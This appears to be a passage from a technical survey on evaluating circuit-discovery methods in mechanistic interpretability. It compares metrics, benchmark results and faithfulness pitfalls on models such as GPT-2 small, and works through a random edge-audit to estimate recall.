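A higher circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, while the best circuit–model distance (CMD) is 0. If faithfulness $f$ is 1.5 for every circuit with less than half the edges and 1 for the rest, CPR is 1.25 and CMD is 0.25. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. CMD is therefore the better measure of whether a circuit describes the model.

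| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI: CMD | CPR | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI: CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 1.21 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.01 | 1.63 |

Exact patching had the best scores on GPT-2 small, but on Qwen-2.5 its CMD was far worse than that of any gradient method. The EAP results on Qwen-2.5 show how much the sign of an edge score can matter. Mueller and colleagues kept the edges with the highest signed scores when computing CPR, and the largest absolute scores when computing CMD. EAP did no better than random on CPR but much better than random on CMD, presumably because it identified many important edges and got the direction of their effects wrong.

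Both areas give little weight to small circuits. Suppose a method's circuits fail completely at 1% of the edges and below, and match the model perfectly from 2% upwards. Its CMD would be about 0.015, as good as the best scores in the table. In GPT-2 small, 1% of the edges is about 325, so these scores are almost no guide to how well a method finds circuits small enough for a person to study. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model still gets a CPR of 0.25, because CPR is calculated using a straight line between the results at 50% and 100% of the edges.

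Scores on the MIB leaderboard, which remains open, have improved more on CPR than on CMD. In the 2025 shared task, the hybrid method from Mondorf and colleagues had an average CMD of 0.03, the same as the EAP-IG baseline. Arad and colleagues report that another entry, which discards edges with unstable signs, had a CMD of 0.01 or 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 and on arithmetic in Llama-3.1 8B. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. They report no planted-circuit score for any of the new methods, so the gains don't show that the methods find more of the right edges.

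### Why a faithful circuit can contain wrong edges

Adding irrelevant edges to a circuit doesn't lower its faithfulness. If 100 real edges reproduce the behaviour, a circuit with those edges and 900 irrelevant ones is just as faithful, but its precision is 10%. Faithfulness also can't show whether a circuit is missing edges that have a substitute, or which of two faithful circuits the model relies on. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls it "strong circuit non-uniqueness" when two such circuits overlap very little.

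A circuit can also match the model because its errors cancel. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that the IOI circuit matched GPT-2 small on average but differed widely from it on many individual prompts. Even on a single prompt, a circuit can match by coincidence. Wu and colleagues point out that adding correct edges to such a circuit may make the match worse, even though they bring the circuit closer to the model's real computation.

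The choice of ablation can greatly change the result. Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* repeated the test with other reasonable choices and obtained values above 100% and below 0%. Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the score, and it fell when ablation covered every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which treated edges separately at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

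Some of these choices change which behavior the circuit has to reproduce. Under zero ablation, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while under mean ablation it needs only the parts that determine which name the model produces.

Geng and colleagues tested whether the more faithful of two circuits is also the better one. They swapped some parts of published circuits for parts outside them, producing many alternatives of equal size. They compared each circuit's faithfulness, measured by KL divergence, with its performance on 100 new prompts. On most tasks, performance meant giving the same answer as the full model, including its mistakes, much as Zhang scores circuits. The table shows how often the more faithful circuit did worse on the new prompts.

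| Task | Values from other prompts | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

The wrongly preferred circuits were on average only 1 to 4 percentage points worse when the removed edges took their values from other prompts, but 5 to 26 points worse under zero ablation. This comparison favours values from other prompts, because Geng and colleagues always used them to measure performance on the new prompts. But on the later-year task, choosing by faithfulness under zero ablation was no better than chance.

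The error rate was higher among circuits that real search methods had found. Even with values from other prompts, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Geng and colleagues suspect that ablating the rest of the model gives the circuit unusual inputs, and that these disrupt some circuits less than others. Restoring selected signals from the intact model corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 cases chosen for this test.

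When the true graph is unknown, it is sensible to report several measurements. The software library released with *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) calculates six diagnostics for each circuit instead of a single faithfulness score.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

In 2024, Shi and colleagues proposed replacing a single score with statistical tests of what a circuit should do. They set three strict requirements:

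- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit should outperform the full model about as often as the model outperforms the circuit.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the score of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to the score of the intact model.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a randomly added path.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
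|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled Tracr programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Passing the equivalence or independence test is weak evidence by itself, because it only means the test found no clear violation. A bad circuit could pass if the test uses too few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

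They also compared the circuits with random ones, which is an easier standard. The IOI and later-year circuits were more faithful than most random circuits, even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. For all four circuits from trained models, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the same number of random edges from outside it. These circuits contain edges that matter, though the strict tests show that most of the circuits are incomplete or too large.

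The removal test can mislead when the replacement values come from corrupted prompts. For IOI and the later-year task, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. Similarly, ablating the 26 IOI heads did more damage than ablating all 144.

### Auditing a random sample of edges

None of these tests estimates how many real edges a search missed in a trained model. A random audit does, and it takes little computation. Suppose a screen keeps 50 of the 7,140 pairs among the 120 residual-stream nodes of GPT-2 small, and 45 of them pass a direct test. The precision is 90%. The researcher then tests 200 of the 7,090 rejected pairs, chosen at random, and 4 pass. Those invented results imply

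$$\text{missed edges} \approx \frac{4}{200} \times 7{,}090 \approx 142, \qquad \text{recall} \approx \frac{45}{45 + 142} \approx 24\%.$$

A screen that is right nine times out of ten could still miss three quarters of the real edges. It rejects 142 times as many pairs as it keeps, so even a tiny failure rate among the rejected pairs can leave out many real edges.

The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only four passes. An exact 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 200 runs from 0.55% to 5.04%, which corresponds to between 39 and 357 missed edges, so the recall could be anywhere from 11% to 54%. Even if none of the 200 pairs had passed, the interval would allow up to 130 missed edges and a recall as low as 26%.

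Leaving impossible pairs out of the sample makes the estimate more precise without testing more pairs. The architecture allows an effect in only 3,630 of the 7,140 pairs. If the 50 kept pairs are among them, 3,580 rejected pairs remain. With the same 142 missed edges, about 8 of 200 sampled pairs would pass. The interval for missed edges would narrow to between 62 and 277, and the interval for recall to between 14% and 42%.

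The direct test also needs a low false-positive rate. If it wrongly passes 1% of unconnected pairs, about two of the four passes are false positives. Correcting for them lowers the estimate to about 72 missed edges and raises the estimated recall to about 39%. If it wrongly passes 5%, we would expect ten false positives among 200 pairs, so four passes would be no evidence of missed edges.

A sound test of whether one node acts through another should give exactly zero for every pair of nodes that the architecture rules out, so these pairs can be used to check the test itself. The direct-influence weight would fail this check because it can be large for unconnected components.

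The natural indirect effect is a suitable test, as it carries forward only the later node's response to the earlier one. Once those responses are saved, testing 250 pairs on 50 prompts takes 12,500 forward passes, compared with 181,500 for all 3,630 possible pairs.

### Choosing the prompts and the comparison pairs

The audit should use prompts that weren't used in the screening. Even if all 7,140 pairs were unrelated, the top 50 would have correlations of about 0.35 or more on 50 screening prompts, but their correlations would average zero on new ones. The researcher should also fix the output score, kind of corruption and passing threshold before looking at the new results. MIB goes further by keeping a private test set for IOI, with names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

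The researcher can test whether the screen is useful by matching each kept pair with a rejected pair that is the same number of layers and tokens apart. The screened GPT-2 experiment did not include this comparison. If 45 of the 50 kept pairs pass and 40 of their matches also pass, the screen has mostly found nodes that are close together.

Matched pairs can't simply replace the random sample, because they include too many close pairs. The researcher can instead divide the rejected pairs into groups by distance and estimate each group separately:

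$$\text{missed edges} \approx \sum_g N_g\,\frac{x_g}{n_g},$$

where group $g$ has $N_g$ rejected pairs, of which the researcher tests $n_g$ and $x_g$ pass. Suppose 60 rejected pairs join the same token's stream in neighbouring layers, and 30 of them pass when the researcher tests them all. If 2 of 140 pairs sampled from the other 3,520 also pass, the estimate is $30 + 50 = 80$ missed edges. This design also takes 200 tests, but it leaves no sampling uncertainty in the group where real edges are most common.

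Testing pairs still can't reveal effects that need three or more components. To find those, a researcher can patch every subset of a small group of components. Ten components have 45 pairs and 1,024 subsets, so testing every subset on 50 prompts takes 51,200 passes. This measures every joint effect among the ten with the rest of the model held in one state. The researcher can then count how many of the real edges in that group the screen found.

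Choosing the group involves a compromise. If the network had 187 real edges, 20 nodes picked at random would have 190 pairs but only about five real edges. Choosing components from a known mechanism, such as the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, would give many more edges to check. But researchers found those heads because their effects were easy to detect, so recall measured on them would probably overstate recall for the whole network.
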